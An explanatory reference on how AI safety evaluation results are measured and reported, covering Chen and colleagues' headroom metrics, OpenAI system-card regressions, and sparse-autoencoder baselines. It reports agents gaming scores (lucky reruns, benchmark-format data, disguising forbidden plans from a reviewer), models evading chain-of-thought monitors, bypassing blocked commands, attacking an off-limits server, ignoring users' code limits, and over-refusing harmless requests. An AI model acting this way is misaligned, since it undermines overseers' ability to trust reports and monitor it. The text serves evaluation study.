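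The two measures differ mainly in their ceiling. Gap recovered uses the best result the researchers obtained, while headroom closed uses a perfect score, which may be unattainable. In one of Chen and colleagues' later experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the headroom on a safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. If the released model is used as the ceiling instead, Sonnet 5's method recovered 90% of the gap (calculated for this reference).

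### Why small headroom is a problem

Dividing by the headroom gives more weight to improvements on benchmarks where the model already does well. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and training adds four correct answers, a gain of two points. The last column below gives the approximate 95% range for a model that has not really changed but is tested on different sets of 200 questions before and after training.

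| Baseline score | Wrong answers at baseline | Headroom closed by four more correct answers | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 2% | ±4 points |
| 50% | 100 | 4% | ±20 points |
| 90% | 20 | 20% | ±59 points |
| 98% | 4 | 100% | More than ±100 points |

These figures were calculated for this report. For a baseline score *b* on *n* questions, the standard error of the share of the gap to a perfect score that is closed is approximately √(2*b*/(*n*(1 − *b*))), which grows without limit as *b* approaches 1. Testing both models on the same questions would narrow the ranges, but the pattern would be similar.

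As shares of headroom, a gain and its reversal also differ in size. A rise from 90% to 98% closes 80% of the headroom, but a fall from 98% to 90% gives −400%. One small regression on an easy benchmark could therefore make the arithmetic mean of several shares very negative.

Chen and colleagues limit the problem by using only benchmarks on which the untrained model scores between 5% and 90%. They also require at least 25 test items per benchmark, and the average is about 200. The minimum still allows unstable results. A 25-item benchmark would qualify if the untrained model got 22 items right, and one more correct answer would then close a third of the headroom.

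Equal shares can also mean very different improvements. Closing half of the headroom is a gain of 45 points from a baseline of 10%, but only 5 points from a baseline of 90%. The agents' 96% on reward hacking and 26% on sycophancy therefore aren't enough to tell which training reduced harmful behaviour more.

### Can one benchmark get worse while the total rises?

In the main experiments, the zero rule stops gains on other benchmarks from offsetting a regression. In a side experiment on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, agents saw scores from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third. The mean, calculated for this reference, would be a gain of 20%, but the study's usual total would be zero because of the regression on the third benchmark.

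A weak result lowers the total even when it is positive. In one sycophancy experiment that limited agents to the simplest training objective, the best method closed 37.0% of the headroom on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another, and its total was 4.5%.

The total share of headroom closed across benchmarks can rise even when a method does worse than an earlier one on one of them. If the earlier method closes 50% of the headroom on each of three benchmarks, its total is 50%. If the next method closes 90%, 90% and 20%, and the third benchmark has half of the combined headroom, its total is 55% despite the drop from 50% to 20% on the third.

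The zero rule also affected a comparison with human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent-designed method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But on three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the study's check for lost capabilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. The people also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

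For two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Many of the untrained models' scores were already close to the safest possible, so one unchanged score could easily have reduced the total to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the formula:

total = (number of measures improved/10) × geometric mean of the shares closed on those measures

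This version can hide a regression. A model that closes 40% of the headroom on nine measures and gets worse on the tenth scores 0.9 × 40% = 36%, which is higher than the 30% scored by a model that closes 30% of the headroom on all ten.

The new formula can even give a small regression a higher total than a small improvement. If the tenth measure had improved by 0.1% of its headroom instead of getting worse, the geometric mean would have included it and the total would have dropped from 36% to 22%. The tenth measure would have to close about 14% of its headroom for the total to get back to 36% (this reference's arithmetic).

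Chen and colleagues recognised that gains could outweigh a loss, so they rejected any model with a statistically significant regression on even one of the ten measures. Only two of the 340 scored submissions for GLM had such a regression, and none of the 227 for Qwen did. Smaller losses were common. Willingness to help with harmful tasks got worse in 135 of the GLM submissions and 51 of the Qwen ones. Many of these losses may be noise, but only 116 GLM submissions and 141 Qwen submissions improved on all ten measures.

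### What the other checks found

The formula covers only the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, so Chen and colleagues added several checks for losses elsewhere. The first, a capability filter, tested every trained model on general knowledge, maths and following precise instructions. It rejected a model if the 95% confidence interval for any of the three scores was entirely below the untrained model's interval.

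All ten winning methods passed, but they all scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. If training had no effect, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in 1,000 times. The ten experiments aren't fully independent, because they used only five different untrained models, but a real loss is still more likely than chance. Maths scores also fell in three cases, including a 10-point drop for the reward hacking method.

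The filter missed these losses because it detects only large differences. If a model follows the instructions in 70% of 200 prompts, its score must fall about 13 points before the two intervals separate. The usual test of a difference would need a fall of only about 9 points (this reference's arithmetic). Chen and colleagues disclose the regressions in an appendix and explain that the filter "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". They describe the methods as "preserving general capability" in the abstract, but as "largely preserving" it in their summary on Anthropic's blog.

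The second check was a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method improved scores on it for all ten failures, which is good evidence that the agents had not just learned the quirks of the scored tests. One hidden benchmark is still a limited safeguard. In the prompt injection experiment with a single scored benchmark, the method closed 69.4% of the headroom on the hidden benchmark, according to the study's chart. A reader who saw only that result would not have known that the method regressed on another test of the same failure.

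The third check was Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested. A judge then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. The agents' chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. No one had used the audits to select the methods, so the audits are stronger evidence than the hidden benchmark, which helped determine which method was audited.

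But a higher total did not always mean a safer model in the audit:

| Method's rank by headroom closed | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive total, but the audit found a significant regression from the untrained model. The top-ranked method did no better in the audit than one in the middle of the ranking. In another experiment, requiring agents to propose more original methods raised the best sycophancy total from 23% to 34%, but the resulting model did worse in the audit, only slightly better than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures in the ranking experiment, so their results don't settle whether gains in headroom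 stop mattering near the top.

The selected methods also improved results on the hidden benchmarks for models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and these models' audit ratings were no worse than those of their baselines. The larger models were still fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

A check for over-refusal had the largest effect on the headline numbers. In the GLM experiment, the model with the highest total, 48.0%, refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed every check had a total of 21.6%. The rejected model did better on nine of the ten safety measures, so without an over-refusal measure, the reported improvement could have been more than twice as large. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in this experiment and 84 of the 90 in the Qwen experiment.

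Even the accepted models had slightly higher average over-refusal ratings than their baselines, at 1.047 against 1.011 for GLM and 1.015 against 1.002 for Qwen. These changes are tiny on a scale from 1 to 10. The models passed the check because the lower ends of their confidence intervals did not exceed the limits, and the Qwen model passed by only 0.001.

### Agents that tried to cheat

The agents could also raise the total without improving a model. Chen and colleagues used language models to search the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Some attempts involved more than one kind:

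- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals, for example by disguising a forbidden plan.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its alignment failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 became a reported result. Rerunning an unchanged method is a form of selective reporting, and it inflates the apparent gain most when headroom is small, because the same random variation then closes a larger share of that headroom.

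The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors found. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent trying harder to get a high score might manipulate the evaluation or choose only its best runs. They recorded each method's description before training and did not let agents change it afterwards. This makes it harder to invent an explanation once the results are known, but it does not prevent an agent from submitting the same method again.

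## How OpenAI's system cards describe lower safety scores

Chen and colleagues rejected any model with a statistically significant regression, and they gave enough detail for readers to work out how large a loss their tests could miss. Developers sometimes appeal to statistical significance without giving that detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes a table of nine safety scores, six of which are lower than those of the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Below the table, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 "performs on par" with GPT-5.4 and that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant".

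### Six lower scores out of nine

The table shows scores on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which are conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. Each score is the share of answers that don't break the company's content policy, so higher is better. Bold marks a regression. The changes and the mean were calculated for this report.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Change in points |
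|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.979 | +0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.000 | 0.993 | **−0.7** |
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | +3.2 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | **−7.5** |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | **−7.5** |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | **−2.8** |
| Violence | 0.831 | 0.846 | +1.5 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | **−0.8** |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | **−2.5** |
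| Unweighted mean | 0.936 | 0.918 | **−1.8** |

The number of lower scores is weak evidence by itself that GPT-5.5 is less safe. If the two models were equally safe, at least six of the nine scores would fall by chance about a quarter of the time. The size of the drops matters more. Extremism and hate account for nearly all of the drop in the mean. Without those two categories, the mean is 0.925 for GPT-5.4 and 0.924 for GPT-5.5. The self-harm score fell by only 2.8 points, but the share of unsafe answers more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.1%.

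OpenAI warns that it deliberately built the test from cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 17.8% of the harassment prompts in the table, but when OpenAI replayed a sample of ordinary conversations, it estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns might break the harassment policy. Likewise, the 7.5% error rate for extremism doesn't mean that 7.5% of GPT-5.5's everyday answers about extremism are unsafe. These caveats don't explain the regressions, though, because GPT-5.4 took the same test.

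A footnote explains one of them. OpenAI investigated the lower hate score and found that it came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and that these translations don't break its policies. This is plausible, and it would mean that the grader was wrong rather than the model. But the card gives no corrected score for either model, so readers can't tell whether the whole 7.5-point gap would disappear. Even without the hate category, five other regressions remain and the mean falls from 0.935 to 0.924.

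### What "not statistically significant" leaves open

The phrase "for most categories" implies that at least one regression was significant, but OpenAI doesn't say which. The table also omits sample sizes and confidence intervals, so readers can't work it out themselves. OpenAI gives sample sizes for some other tests in the same card, including 350 virology questions and more than 600 prompts about gender stereotypes.

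The strength of the extremism result depends heavily on the unreported number of prompts. The smallest test that could produce a score of 0.925 has 40 prompts, of which GPT-5.5 would have answered 37 safely. The table below shows how the evidence changes with the number of prompts (this reference's arithmetic). The *p*-value, from Fisher's exact test, is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally safe.

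| Prompts | Unsafe answers, GPT-5.4 | Unsafe answers, GPT-5.5 | *p* | 95% confidence interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 3 | 0.24 | −3 to 20 points |
| 80 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 | 1 to 15 points |
| 400 | 0 | 30 | Below 0.00000001 | 5 to 11 points |

With 40 prompts, "not statistically significant" would be correct, but the data would also be compatible with a 20-point loss. If GPT-5.5's true rate of unsafe answers were 7.5% and GPT-5.4's were zero, a comparison on 40 prompts would show a significant difference only about 8% of the time. With 400 prompts, the same score would be very strong evidence of a regression.

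The decimals in the published scores give some idea of the sizes of other tests. In the self-harm row, the four models scored 0.926, 0.961, 0.987 and 0.959. If every model answered the same prompts once and the grader marked each answer as safe or unsafe, the test needed at least 458 prompts to produce all four scores. With 460 prompts, GPT-5.4 would have given 6 unsafe answers and GPT-5.5 would have given 19, a difference with a *p*-value of about 0.01. Under the same assumptions, the hate test needed at least 317 prompts, and with 317 the *p*-value would be about 0.002.

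These inferences depend on the assumptions. If some answers went ungraded, for example, the models could have different totals and the self-harm test could be much smaller. Of these two results, only the one for hate, which OpenAI attributes to translations, would remain statistically significant after correction for nine comparisons. A column of sample sizes would settle most of these questions.

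"On par" is also a stronger claim than "not significantly worse". To support it, a developer needs to decide how large a loss would matter and show that any loss is smaller than that. Medical researchers set this limit, called a non-inferiority margin, before a trial (see "What medicine and finance require of those who report results"). If the limit were five points, a 40-prompt test with an interval extending to a 20-point loss could not show that the models were on par.

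OpenAI is more specific about regressions elsewhere in the card. It replayed internal coding tasks and estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 across several categories, almost always at low severity. It described some of the behaviours that became significantly more common, such as ignoring users' limits on code changes and acting when the user had only asked a question. Readers can use that description to decide, for example, to supervise the model more closely on shared code.

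### Counting claims or counting answers

Two results in the same card depend heavily on what is counted. One is about factual errors in conversations that users had previously flagged as inaccurate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct, but that its answers contain an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer, which gives each answer more chances to contain an error.

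An invented example shows how the two figures can fit together. Suppose GPT-5.4 makes 10 claims per answer and 5% of them are wrong, independently of one another. The share of answers with at least one error is then:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If the new model gets 3.85% of its claims wrong, a reduction of 23%, but makes 12.6 claims per answer, the share is:

1 − 0.9615^12.6 = 39%

That is about 3% fewer answers with an error. In this example, the chance that a claim is correct rises from 95% to 96.15%, an increase of only 1.2%. Taken literally, "23% more likely to be correct" is possible only if fewer than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so the figure may be a reduction in wrong claims.

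Both measures improved, so neither hides a regression, and the card shows them side by side. The first figure would matter more to people who check each claim before using it, while people who rely on whole answers would notice little change.

### Adjusting scores for length

The other result comes from HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria written in advance. Longer answers can meet more criteria without being more useful, so OpenAI now subtracts points for length. The company estimated the size of the penalty by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. For the main version of the test, the formula is:

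adjusted score = original score − 2.99 × (length in characters − 2,000)/500

| Model | Original score | Mean length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. By this reference's calculation, GPT-5.1 stays first only if the penalty is below about 0.4 points per 500 characters, and it comes last if the penalty is above about 2.2. Adjusting for length is reasonable, but it makes the ranking of a model that writes long answers depend as much on the estimated penalty as on the model's medical advice.

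With or without the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.4, by 2.5 or 2.7 points, and lower than GPT-5, released the previous year. The card's text discusses only the comparison with GPT-5.4, but readers can find the longer-term decline in the table, which includes all five models and gives the original scores in brackets.

The same formula gives short answers a bonus, so a model can score lower than its predecessor before the adjustment and higher after it. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians with a penalty of 1.47 points, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.5 before the adjustment, down from 64.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its answers were about half as long, so its adjusted score was 60.8, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The appendix describes this as maintained or improved performance.

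On the main HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol's original score fell by 8.5 points and its length-adjusted score by 3.8. OpenAI calls this a regression and adds that the new answers are shorter than those used to estimate the length penalty. Nobody has tested whether a linear adjustment still works for answers under 1,000 characters. Even with a perfect adjustment, readers would have to choose between comparing how good the models' advice is per word and comparing how much of what the patient needs to know they cover.

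### Naming the regressions in GPT-5.1

OpenAI described some regressions more directly five months before the GPT-5.5 card. In the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking in ten of 13 text categories. The addendum describes the overall result as "comparable safety performance", but its next paragraph lists "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content, which OpenAI promises to work on further. The harassment score fell from 0.815 to 0.747 and the hate score from 0.883 to 0.839.

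An average would have hidden nearly all of these declines. The mean of the 13 scores barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.883, because the mental health score rose from 0.466 to 0.684. Without that category, the mean fell from 0.920 to 0.900. OpenAI didn't publish a mean, so these are this reference's calculations.

The list of regressions is incomplete, or at least unclear. The score for sexual content involving minors fell by 5.2 points, more than the score for hate, but readers can't tell whether "disallowed sexual content" includes this category. The score for self-harm instructions fell by 2.9 points and isn't discussed separately. Still, someone who read only the text would learn that the model had become worse in several areas, and roughly which ones.

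In November 2025, OpenAI also singled out a regression on self-harm prompts that include images, where the score fell from 0.976 to 0.936. It devoted a sentence to this four-point drop but none to a 7.5-point drop on extremism in April 2026. The November card doesn't give sample sizes for its tables either, so the difference may reflect the strength of the evidence or just how the cards were written.

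OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster model, with two versions of its predecessor, from August and October. The new model beat the August version in every category but did worse than the October one on mental health, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content. Reporting only the August comparison would have hidden all four regressions. OpenAI calls the regression on emotional reliance "slight". The increase in unsafe answers was small in absolute terms, at 4.1 percentage points, but it almost quadrupled the rate, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

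The November card also treats uncertain gains and losses alike. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant showed a small improvement in mental health and a possible regression in emotional reliance, and it described both as having low statistical confidence. The April card's remark about significance, beneath the table, applies only to the regressions, although readers have just as much reason to doubt the 1.5-point gain on violence.

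### Lower monitorability in the GPT-6 Astra overview

The GPT-6 Astra card reports a regression in its opening summary, where the fifth of seven points is that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well developers can use other models to find signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers.

OpenAI found that Astra often writes shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also has more control over its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters or think about something else. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it.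 OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes evaded monitors when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

OpenAI examined the scores that favoured Astra in the detailed results as sceptically as the losses. In one test, models carried out a secret side task while a monitor watched only their actions. The monitor caught Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts as better monitorability. OpenAI found that Astra had tried just as hard to hide the violation, but less skilfully. Checking gains as well as losses avoids the bias that arises when researchers look for grading errors only in disappointing scores.

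The loss of monitorability could also exaggerate one of the card's main gains. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. The monitor judged misbehaviour partly from the chain of thought, so if Astra's reasoning is less revealing, the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. For this to explain the whole reduction, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems unlikely, because Astra also did much better on tests that count actions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

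The overview is less complete on over-refusal. It describes Astra as a Pareto improvement, meaning that the model handles harmful requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones. A general chart supports this, but two biology tests later in the card don't:

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: allowed harmless requests | 99% | **95.3%** |
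| OpenAI: safe answers to the most severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: didn't over-refuse harmless requests | 98.9% | **97.8%** |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the models with their extra safeguards and found that refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% to 4.7%. In OpenAI's own test, which used the models without those safeguards, the rate doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Many people would accept this increase in exchange for the gains on dangerous requests, but a biologist who read only the overview would not expect it.

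### What confidence intervals add

The Astra card prints 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, and their widths imply roughly 360 to 400 prompts per category (this reference's arithmetic). Readers can use the intervals to find regressions that the text doesn't discuss. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% (8.3% to 14.9%) and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8% (3.6% to 8.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so this regression is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison may still be unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI says attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

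The same explanation applies to the card's largest gain, where Astra refused 97.3% of these prompts. A new model has an advantage on a test made up of attacks that work on older models, even if it is no more robust in general. To limit this problem, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacker that it had not used in training. Both halves still consist of attacks aimed at other models, so the advantage remains.

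The card also names the categories in which it calls a loss "not statistically significant". In the appendix, these are extremism for GPT-6 Sol and sexual content involving minors for GPT-6 Luna. Naming them is a small change from "for most categories", but it lets readers know which results to ask about.

### Replacing tests between cards

The tests also keep changing, which makes it hard to follow one safety measure over several years. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because an older set had become saturated, meaning that scores were close to the maximum. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one that runs over several turns. For GPT-5.5, it dropped two image tests, on the grounds that other tests covered the same harms, and two monitorability tests because of problems with their grading. For GPT-6 Astra, it retired two prompt injection tests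 because recent models had saturated them.

Even tests that keep their names can change. GPT-5.1 Thinking appears in both the November 2025 and April 2026 cards, and the scores for the eight categories that match by name are quite different:

| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking, November card | GPT-5.1 Thinking, April card | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.860 | 0.990 | +13.0 |
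| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.955 | +2.1 |
| Harassment | 0.747 | 0.706 | −4.1 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0 |
| Hate | 0.839 | 0.808 | −3.1 |
| Violence | 0.930 | 0.800 | −13.0 |
| Sexual content | 0.895 | 0.933 | +3.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.901 | 0.916 | +1.5 |

The average absolute difference is 5.1 points, compared with 3.0 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the April card. Scores for a model with the same name therefore changed more, on average, from one card to the next than from one model to its successor. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models and "may vary slightly" from those published at launch, but a 13-point difference is more than slight. Changes to the prompts, the grader or the model could explain it.

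Comparing scores across cards can make an improvement look like a regression, or the reverse. GPT-5.5 scored 0.846 on violence, which is 8.4 points worse than GPT-5.1 scored in the November card but 4.6 points better than GPT-5.1 scored in the April card. The April comparison is better because OpenAI reran the older models under the same conditions. In the Astra card, OpenAI says readers should generally not compare that card's scores with those in earlier cards.

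Rerunning old models on new tests solves the problem as long as the company keeps those models in the table. The April table goes back three models. Readers would not see a slow decline over six or seven models if each card compared a new model only with its recent predecessors, on a test that had changed since the last decline.

A saturated test can still detect a regression, since a model with a perfect score has plenty of room to fall. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 1.000 in the extremism category, so it looked saturated by the time OpenAI tested GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had retired it then, nobody outside the company would have seen the score fall to 0.925. There are still good reasons to replace a saturated test. If every recent model scores 99.9%, the test can't show which is best, and publishing the results makes a card longer without telling readers much.

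Developers can get both benefits by keeping old tests as a pass-or-fail check after they stop using them to measure progress. OpenAI does something similar with jailbreaks. It tested Astra against attacks that had worked in the past and reports no material regressions. OpenAI could extend this to its other retired tests by adding a line to each card that says how many it reran and which ones got worse.

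Tests can also change within a single card. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had updated five of its alignment tests by 22 September. On the updated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of trying to get around a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%, and its rate of attacking an off-limits server rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. OpenAI kept the original results in the main text, put the new ones in an appendix and recorded the update in a change log, so readers who see different figures quoted can tell that the tests changed. It also disclosed in the log that a misconfiguration had affected Astra's health scores.

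OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on 7 October, lists two tests, MentalHealthBench and Blocker Deception, that were not in the September card. Blocker Deception also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

### How other developers compare

Anthropic's recent practice is closer to the Astra overview than to the GPT-5.5 table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls its performance on standard safety tests "broadly comparable" to Claude Opus 5's, much as OpenAI would, but the executive summary then lists the exceptions. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single prompts, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, but better on biological weapons. As an agent without its usual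 safeguards, it refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

The summary gives no figures for these regressions, so readers need the full card to judge their size. The summary also uses the margin of error to excuse a lower score on election integrity. The difference is that Anthropic names the category and the other regressions alongside it.

Companies now commonly compare safety results between versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, and six compare them across versions. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reports changes in safety and refusal rates from Gemini 3 Pro. One researcher scored all the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The survey didn't cover whether companies mention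 regressions in their summaries, so it can't show how typical the GPT-5.5 card is.

The two sets of GPT-5.1 scores are hard to reconcile partly because companies can change a model, or the filters and instructions around it, after release while keeping its name. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of nine companies, Anthropic, identifies the exact version it tested in a form customers can request, and they count even this as partial. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 uses the name "gpt-5-thinking", while customers choose between dated versions, and no public information links that name to a particular version. None of the nine companies lets outsiders confirm that the model currently in use is the one in the safety report.

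When a published score for an old model changes by 13 points, outsiders can't tell whether the company changed the model or the test. An independent test could help, but the terms of service may prohibit it. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking outright, and Abraham and Bucknall judge that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI's clauses against building competing products could plausibly cover it too. Proposed templates for evaluation reports would at least require developers to record the model version and the number of test items (see "Reporting standards proposed for AI evaluations").

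## Choosing what to compare against

Even when every model takes the same test, as in OpenAI's April table, a comparison can mislead if the baseline is weak or the most important baseline is missing. Sparse autoencoders, for example, looked like a clear advance in explaining how language models work internally until researchers compared them with simpler methods.

A model's activations are hard to interpret because one number in them can respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A common way to train an SAE is to minimise this quantity:

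loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

Here *x* is the original activations, *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of them and *z* is the list of features. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

### Testing SAEs on 113 tasks

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's features directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) instead tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of training probes to classify text. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and mainly used Google's Gemma 2 9B.

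The baselines were five ordinary types of classifier, including logistic regression, that read the activations directly. The SAE probes read only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the probe that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options:

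benefit of SAEs = mean over tasks of (test score with SAE probes available − test score without them)

They call this approach the "quiver of arrows" because it measures what a new method, or arrow, adds to the ones a researcher already has. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when a probe wins on the validation data by luck. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and logistic regression scores 0.90, the researcher will choose the SAE probe, even if it later scores 0.88 on test data and logistic regression scores 0.90.

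Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful when training data was scarce or poor. They tried training sets of as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, logistic regression generally did better than SAEs. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French.

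### Why picking the winning datasets is misleading

An author could have reported only the tasks on which SAE probes did best. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, calculated how misleading that can be. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one and the measured difference on each dataset is pure noise. The chance that at least one of *N* datasets shows a significant gain at the 5% level is:

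1 − 0.95^*N*

For 113 datasets, this is 99.7%. Requiring authors to report many datasets doesn't solve the problem. If an author tests a method with no real advantage on 100 datasets and reports the best 50, the average reported gain will be about 0.8 standard deviations. A standard test that assumes the 50 are a fair sample would put the probability of such a gain by chance at about 1 in 100 million (this reference's arithmetic).

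Komiyama and Maehara also tried this with two real methods on 66 datasets. Gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression on most of them, but by selecting a subset they could support the false claim that logistic regression was better. They propose that an inspector test a method on a fresh, unbiased sample of datasets and check whether its average gain matches the published one.

The quiver test avoids this problem because every task counts, including those on which the new method loses. It also selects each probe using only information a practitioner would have. However, a method that only matches the existing ones earns no credit, even if its results are easier to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues also used five types of classifier for the baselines but only logistic regression for the SAE probes, though they tried several SAEs.

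### How apparent wins shrank

Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues had found that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that it used a single dataset and a weak baseline. Its SAE probes took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and its baseline did the same with the raw activations, which works poorly. To see how much this mattered, they compared three set-ups:

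| Comparison | Share of datasets on which SAEs won |
|---|---|
| Both probes read only the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe reads the whole text, baseline reads only the last token | 19.6% |
| Both can read the whole text, with a better baseline that learns which tokens matter | 8.7% |

A paper with only the first two rows could have reported a ninefold increase in the win rate, but more than half of those wins disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole text. The number of wins is small. By this reference's calculation, the percentages are consistent with one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60.

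The same thing happened when they used SAEs to look for problems in datasets. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the mismatched labels turned out to be wrong, but logistic regression could find such errors too. Another feature showed that AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely to end in a full stop than human-written ones. Logistic regression also found this.

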